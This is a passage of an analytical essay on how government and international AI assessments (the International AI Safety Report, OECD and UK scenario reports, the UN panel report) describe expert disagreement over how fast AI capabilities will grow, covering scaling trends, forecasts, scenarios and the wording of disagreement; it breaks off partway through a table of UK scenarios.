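# How official AI assessments present expert disagreement over rapid capability growth

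## The official assessments and the dispute they report

Official assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are reports on the evidence, commissioned by governments or international bodies to inform policy without prescribing it. Most cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The United Kingdom, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) have all sponsored such assessments since 2023, and well over a hundred researchers have written, advised on or reviewed them.

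The contributors agree that AI capabilities have grown quickly, but disagree on whether they will level off, grow more slowly, continue at the recent rate or speed up sharply. The dispute matters to governments because passing a law or retraining a workforce takes years, and they need to plan for the kind of AI that will exist by then.

### The documents and their standing

The longest-running series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on the most advanced AI. The British government, as host, commissioned the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair it. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) came out in May as an interim version, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated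 by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN.

The full version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), involved 96 experts and came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3. The results were strong enough that Bengio added a note at the front about what they might mean for the speed of progress.

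Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026 for a summit in India, using evidence from before December 2025. They narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capability, and added forecasts and scenarios they had developed with outside organisations. More than 100 experts took part. The list of countries represented on the advisory panel does not include the United States, whose Department of Commerce supplied a member in 2024 and 2025.

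The three assessments are not binding and do not recommend specific policies. Each has a disclaimer saying that it is a synthesis of research and should not be taken as the view of the governments that supported it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic and policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries, published Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues' *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* on 3 February 2026. The paper lays out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerating progress. It is a working paper, and the OECD asks readers not to report it as the official view of the organisation or its members. The authors, who work in the OECD's foresight unit and its AI division, reviewed the literature, interviewed outside experts and used information available up to October 2025.

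The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, produced its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 but did not release them until April 2025, as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. In June 2026 it published a new set of five, *AI Scenarios 2030*, developed with the government's AI Security Institute and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GO-Science wrote both sets mainly for other parts of the government, but both carry a notice that they are not a statement of government policy.

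The most recent document, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), has the widest political base. It is the first product of a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Members serve in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and it excludes military uses of AI. Members affirm broad agreement with the findings but are not each expected to endorse every point, and the report does not represent the UN's own views.

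Many of the same people worked on these documents, and some of the documents draw on one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Bengio chairs the safety reports and co-chairs the UN panel. Of the nine external experts whom Hobbs and colleagues thank by name, seven worked on the 2026 safety report, Bengio as Chair and the other six as senior advisers. Bengio and colleagues in turn use the OECD's four scenarios to illustrate possible futures, and the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report as evidence that capabilities are still improving. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser who wrote the foreword to the 2026 British scenarios, sat on the advisory panel for the interim report. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, and these people do not all think alike.

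### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The UK government set the drafting rules for its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) in February 2024, when it published the project's principles and procedures. Under these rules, the Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final decision on scope and content, including the wording of the final version. The writing group is independent of the governments that sponsor the work. In 2026 it had more than 30 members from universities, think tanks and research organisations, and under the Chair's leadership it had full discretion over the text.

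Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country or organisation nominates a member. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice while a report is being written. Bengio and colleagues describe its role in the 2026 edition as technical feedback only. Specialists outside the project read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. In 2026 the industry reviewers included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers and the Chair decide which comments to accept.

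Companies and governments both commented on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The writers were free to adopt those comments, but neither group had a veto. Officials write on the report's page that neither industry nor government influenced the content, which is too strong if taken literally.

The rules also cover two kinds of disagreement. When the wider expert community is split, the writers must acknowledge the split, explain the reasons for it, and present the debate objectively. When members of the advisory panel object to the draft, the Chair seeks consensus and, if he cannot find it, decides. Members who still object may ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. The interim report closes with a section headed "Differing views". These procedures applied only to the interim report and the 2025 report, but the division of roles looks much the same in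 2026.

The International AI Safety Report's writing group, backed by the Chair, decides how many sides of the dispute over pace to present, how to describe each side and how much space to give it. The UK government modelled its principles for the report partly on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. At the IPCC, however, member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line before publication, which gives every government a chance to weaken a sentence and makes it awkward for any of them to disown the result. No government has negotiated or endorsed the AI report's description of the disagreement.

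### The dispute over pace

Three inputs drive progress in general-purpose AI: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power, including chips and supporting infrastructure, used to train and run a model. Algorithms are the methods of training and use, and better ones reach the same performance with less compute. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold per year, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six per year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold per year. Because gains in compute and efficiency multiply, a developer with five times the compute and two to six times the efficiency can do what would have taken 10 to 30 times the compute a year earlier.

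Small differences in assumptions change projections a lot at such growth rates. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary box that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but in the main text that the current trend would lead to roughly 3,000 times today's level. Fivefold annual growth gives the smaller number after three years (5³ = 125) and the larger after five (5⁵ = 3,125).

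Researchers have found that model performance improves fairly regularly as these inputs grow, a pattern they call scaling laws. The laws have held from small research models up to systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But they are only patterns in past data, and the technical scores they predict may not translate into useful work.

Most participants in the dispute accept this history but disagree about whether the inputs can keep growing, whether increasing them will keep improving capability, and whether AI systems will begin to do a large share of the research.

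Of the reasons to expect a slowdown, physical limits are the easiest to state and, at least until 2030, probably the weakest. At current growth rates, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. Bengio and colleagues still expect that energy will probably not stop the growth of compute this decade, because the United States is building the supply and can link data centres across regions. They take a similar view of chips, provided that investment holds up.

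Data is a harder case. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are approaching that size. Developers can use images and video, which are plentiful but carry less meaning per unit, or have models generate their own training material. Model-generated material works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Strategic planning and creative writing have no such check, and errors may build up as models learn from the output of earlier models.

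Another constraint is money. The computing for a single leading training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If customers do not pay enough to justify this, investors will pull back and the fivefold yearly growth will slow. Figures in the United Nations panel's report weaken this argument but do not refute it. Leading AI companies' combined revenue rose from an annual rate of about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. But over the same period, capital spending by five large American technology companies rose to about $650 billion a year, so investors are still betting on future revenue.

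The deepest doubt is whether models can generalise, that is, apply what they have learned to unfamiliar kinds of problem. Recent gains have been largest in mathematics, programming and science. Hobbs and colleagues report that some experts think today's models work mainly by sophisticated memorisation, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, capabilities would reach a ceiling that would be expensive to raise by adding compute. Others disagree, citing evidence that advanced models carry out at least some elements of reasoning. The UN panel records a rise in the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. That rise is hard to reconcile with a general plateau, but it is weaker evidence about work in which nobody can mark the answer right or wrong, and a sceptic about generalisation can accept the score without changing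 position.

**Reasons to expect steady growth.** The trends have held for years and the inputs can physically keep growing until about 2030, so the simplest expectation is that the trends will continue. This argument now rests mainly on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, derives it from software and research tasks that range from quick fixes to projects of several days. The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In 2025, the leading systems succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, but at a required success rate of 80%, their horizon was only 20 to 30 minutes.

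According to the 2026 safety report, the 80% horizon has doubled about every seven months. Seven doublings from 30 minutes would take 49 months, or about four years, and give a horizon of 64 hours, or eight working days. This is roughly how Bengio and colleagues arrive at tasks of several days by 2030. The calculation holds only if the doubling time stays the same. The test tasks also have clearer specifications than real work and require less coordination with other people, so a long horizon on the test may overstate what a system can do in an office. The figures also go out of date quickly. GO-Science puts the 50% horizon at 12 hours as of February 2026.

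The main reason to expect acceleration is a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Part of this loop is already visible. The UN panel cites a report that AI developers now use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, though their success rates fell on tasks of eight hours. The panel adds that models have improved since those tests, so the results are a lower bound on what current models can do.

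The main question is what research involves besides coding. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project runs twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding will help. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers also have to deal with ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm is better. Those who expect acceleration reply, in effect, that AI will take over these parts too. If it does, and each advance makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years.

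Growth appears to have sped up. The UN panel reproduces an index of about 40 benchmarks, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, on which frontier models gained 8.1 points per year before April 2024 and 15.3 points per year afterwards. The doubling time of METR's horizon shortened from 6.6 to 4.6 months after October 2024. These figures are evidence against the view that a slowdown had already begun. They do not prove that there is a feedback loop, because a new training method could also speed up growth once, until its gains ran out. Bengio and colleagues write that there is minimal empirical understanding of how the loop works in practice and little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely.

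The arguments are compatible. A feedback loop could start and then run into a chip shortage, or a new method could end a plateau. Some people on different sides may disagree less about the mechanisms than about which will matter first.

### Influence without recommendations

All these documents leave decisions to governments. But whether to regulate now or wait depends heavily on how fast capabilities will grow, which is why the safety reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action risks bad policy and delay risks harm. A sentence about pace can therefore influence policy much as a recommendation would. The same expert opinions could be summarized in ways that lead an official to different plans. If she reads that most experts expect steady growth and a few expect acceleration, she will probably plan for steady growth and keep a contingency plan for acceleration. If she reads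 that several trajectories are plausible and nobody can rank them, she has reason to divide her effort evenly among them.

Bengio and colleagues write that gaps in the evidence make contingency planning across multiple scenarios "essential", and that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid changes in the rate of progress. They don't recommend a particular law here. The case for both remarks depends on the dispute being unresolved, and would be weaker if they had named one trajectory as the most likely.

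The route is more direct in Britain, where departments have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test their policies. GO-Science wants the new set to be a shared baseline for thinking about AI across government. Officials who test a plan against that baseline will examine the futures GO-Science chose to describe and are less likely to examine others.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, according to the report's web page. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the report was meant to inform. The panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, but that restriction did not apply to Secretary-General António Guterres, who told governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

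## Attributing views to "some experts" and "others"

Official assessments often describe disagreement among specialists with a sentence of the form "some experts think X, while others think Y". This is group attribution, which means reporting that a group holds a view without giving names, numbers or shares. Readers learn that there are at least two positions and that somebody qualified holds each of them, but not how many people hold them, how sure they are, or what would change their minds.

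Other ways of reporting disagreement give readers more information than attributing views to "some experts" and "others". A head count gives the number of people in a described population who chose each answer. A named position links a claim to an author and a publication, so anyone can look up the argument and later check whether it held. In a recorded dissent, a participant objects to the assessment itself under their own name. If AI progress had stopped in 2025, no one could have held "other experts" to their prediction, because the group has no fixed members.

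The international safety reports are somewhat better than this in practice, because many such sentences have reference numbers. Readers can use these to look up at least some of the experts being described.

### How the wording changed between 2024 and 2026

All three editions describe the dispute over pace in an opening summary and again in the chapter on capabilities.

| Edition | Opening summary | Chapter on capabilities | Period |
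|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2024 | Some experts think a slowdown "by far most likely"; others think extremely rapid progress "possible or likely" | Experts "variously support the possibility" of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | "the near future" |
| Full, 2025 | Progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Some experts doubt that more training resources will be enough; others expect them to remain "the key ingredient" | "the coming months and years" |
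| Second, 2026 | Progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically | "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" | To 2030 |

The summary in Bengio's interim report is the only one of the three that indicates how strongly experts hold their views, but the two views it describes are compatible. Someone who gives a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance thinks the first is by far the most likely and the second is possible, and so belongs to both groups. The wording in the chapter is weaker still. An expert supports the possibility of an outcome just by not ruling it out, so a cautious expert could support all three. The chapter presents the sentence as a description of disagreement, but it would also be true if every expert held the same uncertain view.

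In the 2025 edition, Bengio kept this second sentence word for word in the executive summary. The key findings, which come first and which more officials will read, do not attribute the range to experts. They state as the report's own view that progress could be slow, extremely rapid or anything in between. This is a claim about uncertainty rather than disagreement, and experts can disagree about a question that the evidence more or less settles, or agree that a question is wide open. A reader of the key findings alone would not know that some people thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome.

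Bengio and colleagues made two improvements in 2026. First, they compared the possible paths with the recent rate of progress and gave an end date, whereas "rapid" had previously had no stated baseline. Second, they divided the disagreement into narrower ones. In the chapter on capabilities by 2030, experts disagree about at least six questions, including whether the growth in inputs will continue, whether gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields, and how fast organisations will adopt what the laboratories produce. This is more useful than a single split, although a reader still cannot tell whether the same experts take the same side on all six.

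The statement about "little expert consensus" appears in the chapter's summary box but not in the executive summary. It is also easy to read too much into, because it applies both to a field divided 60–30–10, which has a clear favourite, and to one divided into equal thirds.

The introduction to the 2026 chapter also leaves out anyone who expects progress to continue at about the present rate, which is odd because steady growth is one of the three paths in the executive summary. It mentions some who expect a plateau or a slowdown from shortages, and others who expect acceleration. The closest it comes to steady growth is a conditional statement that experts expect substantial advances if the trends in compute, algorithms and data continue.

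### Whether more scaling is enough

The interim report attributes opposing views on how far scaling, or training models with more compute and data, can go to unnamed groups. "Some AI researchers" judge that past scaling brought meaningful advances in understanding and reasoning. They think that much more compute, with perhaps moderate new ideas, could produce systems that match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks. "Other researchers" are sceptical. They argue that deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind all the leading models, lacks crucial parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible internal model of the world. They think these will require major conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict, as well as or instead of scaling.

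The writers cite one work for the first group, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Bengio is the first of its more than 20 authors, and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, is the last. Three of the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, are also co-authors. In the full edition, Bengio cites a later version of the paper, from *Science*. Geoffrey Hinton, another co-author, had joined the advisers by the time that edition appeared.

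The "some AI researchers" in this passage include the Chair, who has the final say over the text. This isn't improper, since these are prominent researchers and it would be strange to leave out a view because the Chair holds it. But readers will take the phrase to mean people outside the project. The reference lists already mark work from AI companies with an asterisk, but they don't mark work by the report's own leaders, though that connection seems at least as relevant here.

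None of the four sceptics cited is on the contributor lists for 2024 or 2025. They are Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute; Judea Pearl, known for his work on causation, and his co-author Dana Mackenzie; and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Three of the works cited predate ChatGPT, namely a 2018 address by LeCun, the 2019 edition of Pearl and Mackenzie's book, and a 2021 paper by Mitchell. The interim report also cites two pieces by Mitchell from 2023, one of which compares GPT-4 with people on abstraction and reasoning tasks. An argument about the limits of a method can still apply to newer models, and the sceptics may well have stood by theirs. But the 2025 edition cites the same three older works again, and its readers cannot tell which objections the sceptics would have raised about the models available by then.

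The disagreement is partly about facts. Researchers can test, for example, whether a given model can handle a causal problem it has not seen before. But much of the disagreement depends on definitions. The interim report notes that terms such as "reasoning" and "common sense" often have no clear definition in the field. The line between the two camps is also blurry, since one side allows for moderate innovations, the other says significant breakthroughs are needed, and there is no agreed way to tell a moderate innovation from a significant breakthrough.

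Both camps can reasonably cite OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, in support of their view. Its developers trained it to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which let it use more compute on each problem. The 2025 report describes this as a new and potentially more effective kind of scaling. Someone in the first camp can count o1 as a successful refinement of existing methods, while a sceptic can call it a new idea that was needed because making models bigger had not been enough alone.

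The passage also takes human-level performance on most cognitive tasks as its end point and gives no date for reaching it, so it is not quite about pace. A person could believe that this goal needs a breakthrough and still expect very fast progress in programming over the next three years. The interim report rightly acknowledges that the two views are "not necessarily incompatible", but their compatibility rather weakens the passage as an explanation of why experts expect different speeds.

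The 2024 interim report and the 2025 report describe the same two camps, but the balance of evidence they present differs. The interim report adds that the significant limitations of current systems support the sceptics. The 2025 report adds support for the optimists, citing the consistency of scaling laws and the way larger models overcame the weaknesses of early ones. It acknowledges that current systems rely at least partly on memorisation, then closes with o1 as a possible way around the remaining limits. These changes suggest that the assessment moved somewhat towards the optimists. The 2025 report does not state this, and attributing both views to "some" and "others" makes the shift hard to notice.

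### Whether AI will speed up AI research

The early assessments, by contrast, did not describe opposing camps on the research feedback loop. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues noted that language models were already helping with programming and the selection of training data, and that the effect on progress would become harder to predict as the models improved. In 2025 they called the effect "understudied". They first wrote in 2026 that experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically accelerate progress in the coming decade.

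Ignorance and disagreement are easy to confuse here. Experts may well disagree about a question that has received little study, but the lack of study is more important for an official to know about. It suggests that she should fund research, whereas a mature disagreement between well-informed camps suggests that more research may not settle the matter soon. The 2026 assessment describes both, but it presents the disagreement first, and readers learn how little has been measured only when they reach the list of evidence gaps.

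The chapter cites two works for the claim that progress will accelerate: a set of interviews with AI researchers by David Owen of Epoch AI, and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI. The opposing half of the sentence, about plateaus and shortages, has no reference, although the chapter later covers data, energy and investment at length.

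Eth and Davidson's argument is more conditional than the sentence it supports in the 2026 report. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better AI would speed up research, but each further improvement would be harder to find. Progress would accelerate if software improved faster than the effort needed to improve it rose, and Eth and Davidson judge from past data that it probably does. The 2026 report presents this as the view that progress "will accelerate further" and omits the condition of full automation. Someone who doubts that full automation will arrive by 2030 could accept the whole argument and still expect no acceleration before then.

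This dispute is more factual than the one about scaling. The 2026 assessment names two of the unknowns, both of which companies could measure: how much human oversight automated research will need, and whether large, slow experiments will hold it back. The statement of disagreement covers "the coming decade", while the chapter as a whole runs to 2030, so an expert who expects a sharp acceleration in 2033 expects it within the first period but not the second. The numerical forecasts that follow in the same passage at least use a fixed threshold and a shorter period.

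### Published positions behind the unnamed groups

Sceptics about rapid change often point to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They argue that AI methods, the useful products built with them, and the adoption of those products each advance at their own speed. Organisations have to change how they work, and they have good reason to go slowly in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

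This essay's main argument is about how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory. That argument would still hold if test scores rose for several more years, so it would be a mistake to group the essay with those who expect a plateau. The closest match in the work of Bengio and colleagues is a passage about deployment, where some take the fast uptake of AI tools in certain sectors as a sign that adoption will speed up once organisations see concrete gains. "Other researchers" contend that organisations and regulators take years to adapt, whatever the technology can do.

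Attributing the two views to "some experts" and "others" makes them look like two guesses about a single speed. Naming the researchers makes it easier to see that their claims are about different things. Eth and Davidson's is about what happens inside AI laboratories once machines do the research, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about how long offices and hospitals take to absorb a new technology. Both could be right, since software could improve at an extraordinary rate while most of the economy changed slowly. They would still disagree about how dangerous or important such a period would be, but their arguments bear on different parts of an official's job. The first matters most for the security of the laboratories and for misuse by people who need no institution's permission. The second matters more for forecasts of employment.

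Several of these people helped to produce the reports. Narayanan has been a senior adviser to all three editions. Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 report and stayed for 2026, when Davidson also joined. The contributor list does not show who drafted which section, so no sentence can be attributed to Davidson or Kapoor. But people who had written some of the best-known statements on different sides of this debate worked on the same team, and each could object if a draft misrepresented his argument. Group attribution hides this strength of the process from readers, who would have more reason to trust the text's account of the debate if they knew that Davidson and Kapoor had both worked on it.

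Naming people can lead readers to compare reputations instead of arguments, and it may give two or three much-cited authors more authority than they deserve. People also change their minds, sometimes between draft and publication. These seem like reasons to name a few representative works in the sentence ("for example, Eth and Davidson") rather than list who believes what. The reference numbers already partly serve this purpose for readers who follow them, but most busy officials won't.

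### Equal weight and the problem of whom to count

The main objection to group attribution is that it gives a small minority and a large majority the same weight. Suppose that of 100 experts, five expect a plateau, 90 expect steady growth and five expect acceleration. "Some expect a plateau, while others expect acceleration" is true, but it would also be true if the numbers were 45, 10 and 45, and an official should plan quite differently in the two cases. Critics of journalism call the first case false balance, where a reporter gives equal time to two sides when nearly all the specialists are on one of them, or on neither. False balance could make a fringe prediction of either explosive growth or stagnation look respectable.

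The usual objection to counting experts is that there is no agreed population to count. Machine-learning researchers know how models work but may know little about power grids or capital markets. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased systems, but they also have money and reputations at stake. To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio took no input from private-sector representatives for the interim report, then invited it for the next edition. Economists, professional forecasters and the people whom the OECD interviewed for its scenarios would all give different totals, so the choice of population would partly determine the result.

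That is a good reason not to present a percentage as the opinion of science, but a weaker reason to give no indication of weight, since the writers give rough indications elsewhere. The interim report says that "most experts agree" on a list of things that general-purpose AI can and cannot do, and that "many AI researchers agree" that scaling has driven most of the recent gains. The 2025 report describes a "broad consensus" that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. None of these statements includes a defined population or a count, so the writers evidently felt able to judge where most of the field stood without them. They may have found no majority view on pace, which would be worth stating, but "some" and "others" don't show whether they looked for one.

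The secretariat could also have polled the reports' own contributors, a group whose membership is not in dispute. The 2024 and 2025 reports state on behalf of all their contributors that they continue to disagree about several questions, "minor and major", including questions about capabilities. The secretariat could have asked each contributor which path they thought most likely and printed the totals. The totals would not have represented the field, because the contributors were not chosen as a sample of it, and some panel members are officials who might have hesitated to answer. But readers would have known exactly who the experts were, and repeating the question in each edition would have shown which way opinion was moving.

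Even a perfect count of experts on each side would only measure opinion, and opinion in this field has a mixed record. The 2025 report notes that progress has often surpassed experts' expectations on widely used measures. If a majority has repeatedly underestimated progress, its view is a poor guide unless readers correct for that bias. This is probably the best argument for using the available space for reasons and evidence. But it holds only if the reasons are given in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. The passages on scaling come closer to that than the one-line summaries do.

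### What the Chair's note on o3 adds

One statement about pace in the 2025 report comes from an identifiable person. In a two-page note on the early test results for OpenAI's o3 model, Bengio reports that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, he writes, it reached a level that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

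With the words "including myself", Bengio tells readers that he made a prediction, that it was wrong, and in which direction. If he had written only that the results surprised some experts, readers would not know whether those were the people responsible for the rest of the document. His admission also gives readers grounds to suspect that other cautious judgements in the report, made before o3, are out of date. Bengio makes a similar point when he asks readers to bear in mind that AI has gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments.

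The note also gives more weight to the upper part of the range in the key findings, which allow for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress. A dagger beside the sentence giving that range directs readers to the note. In it, Bengio writes that the o3 results are evidence that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate", because letting a model use more compute on each problem may overcome earlier limitations. He also mentions DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, as a sign that researchers are bringing down the cost of doing so.

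Bengio's note nudges readers only cautiously. He gives no probability, and he points out that there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended work in the real world. The note is also one man's reading, and he had already signed the paper that represents the optimists in the passage on scaling. A sceptic such as Mitchell might have read the same scores differently, but the report has no companion note by a sceptic. Readers can discount for all this because they know whose judgement it is. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio calls the pace of progress a source of "daunting challenges" but does not say which path he expects.

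### Recorded dissents

The interim report has a section where members of the advisory panel could record unresolved objections. It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, he objects that the report's tone is excessively negative and could give policymakers the impression that the outlook is bleak whatever they do. In the second, he asks future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and calls the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither entry concerns the pace of progress. The tables of contents for the 2025 and 2026 reports list no such section.

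The absence of a dissent about pace is weak evidence that the panel was content with how the writers had described it, because group attribution leaves very little to dissent from. A panel member convinced that progress was about to stall and one who expected it to explode could both find their opinions in the text, credited to "some experts". To object, a member would have had to argue that the other view should be left out, or that the writers should have said which view most experts held. Only panel members could record a dissent. Kapoor and Narayanan, as a writer and a senior adviser in 2025, could argue over the draft but had no right to add a dissent of their own.

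## Scenarios without probabilities

Assessments can also handle disagreement by describing the futures that experts have in mind instead of the experts themselves. Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030 for the OECD, and GO-Science wrote five for the British government. Each scenario is a coherent description of one possible future that officials can test plans against. Neither team gave any of its scenarios a probability.

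A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a good one includes a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that by June 2030 AI systems will complete software projects that take a person a month. In July 2030 anyone can check whether they did and, after enough such forecasts, whether the events she gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

A conditional projection is a statement of what follows if a trend or assumption holds. Bengio and colleagues made one when they wrote that by 2030 AI will manage software tasks that take several days if it keeps improving at its current rate. Such a projection can be correct even if the trend ends next month, and someone can make it without expecting the trend to last.

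Someone who writes a scenario claims only that events could unfold as described, so she is not wrong if they unfold differently. A critic can fault her only by showing that the scenario contradicts itself, could never have happened, or was no use for planning.

In practice the categories overlap. Hobbs and colleagues include a conditional projection in each of their scenarios. Readers can also easily mistake a scenario called "Progress Continues" for a forecast, since most people expect things to go on roughly as they are.

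### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD scenarios differ mainly in how fast the best AI systems improve between late 2025 and mid-2030. The last column of the table below gives the length of the software tasks that those systems would complete in about half of attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a human.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Pathway | Historical analogue | Software tasks |
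|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025: quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of detailed prompting and review | Training methods hit fundamental limits or investment drops, and no major innovation arrives | Airliner speed, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days, with people checking important decisions | Existing methods mature, returns fall and investors hold back | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s | 2 days |
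| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, given high-level direction | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep paying off as they have done | Moore's law, the doubling of chip computing power about every two years for five decades | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at most or all cognitive work, and able to revise their own strategic plans | Scaling and breakthroughs combine with AI's growing contribution to AI research | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 | More than 1 month |

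Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems scored 2 or 3 on every scale in late 2024, and they still score 2 or 3 in 2030 if progress stalls. In the slow scenario, they gain a point in language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning). If progress is steady, they reach 4 on six scales and 3 on the rest. In the accelerating scenario, they reach 5 on every scale except physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, where they reach 4.

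For these scores, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the different abilities keep improving at their present relative speeds. Because that may not happen, they add two variants to each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress is fast but memory lags behind, so systems fail at any task that requires them to remember what they learn on the job. The two variants of the accelerating scenario are superintelligence and human-level ability on all nine scales. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that all four scenarios and eight variants are plausible, so their range for 2030 runs from the AI of 2025 to machines that outdo the most capable people at nearly everything.

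The historical analogues make the scenarios easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for them. Each shows only that one technology once followed a similar curve. Estimating how often technologies plateau would require a sample chosen without regard to how they turned out, and these four examples were chosen to fit the four curves. The mechanisms also differ. Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and nobody has identified a comparable barrier for AI. Sequencing became cheap because people invented new methods, whereas much of the case for expecting AI progress to accelerate depends on AI helping to improve itself, which sequencing machines did not do.

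The lists of arguments for and against each scenario are more useful. The case against a stall has only two points, both about likelihood: some algorithmic advances are likely by 2030, and further scaling is likely to bring at least small gains even if it disappoints. The case against acceleration is longer, but it mostly describes what "may" or "could" hinder it. A careful reader could infer that Hobbs and colleagues think a complete standstill is improbable, though they never rank the scenarios.

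Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from a literature review, extrapolation of past trends, and interviews with nine experts, whom they chose for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. Eight held university posts, and the ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. None was listed as working in finance, energy, or a company that builds frontier models, although investment and power supply are central to several of the pathways. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures later reviewed the drafts.

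### The British scenarios

GO-Science wrote its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023. It started with a list of 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, such as the cost of computing and the level of public trust, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

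The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for a diverse and interesting set of these to help choose the final five, so a scenario's inclusion isn't evidence that anyone thought it likely. More than 70 experts contributed to the project through workshops and reviews.

For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept this framework but made job losses to AI a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. It also rewrote the evidence and all five stories. It describes no second round of elimination and voting, which would have started from 64 combinations with six uncertainties, so the new scenarios are best understood as an expert revision of the old ones.

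Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six uncertainties. A higher score means more capable AI, more developers and wider access, better security, wider adoption, more displacement of workers, or more international cooperation.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
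| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
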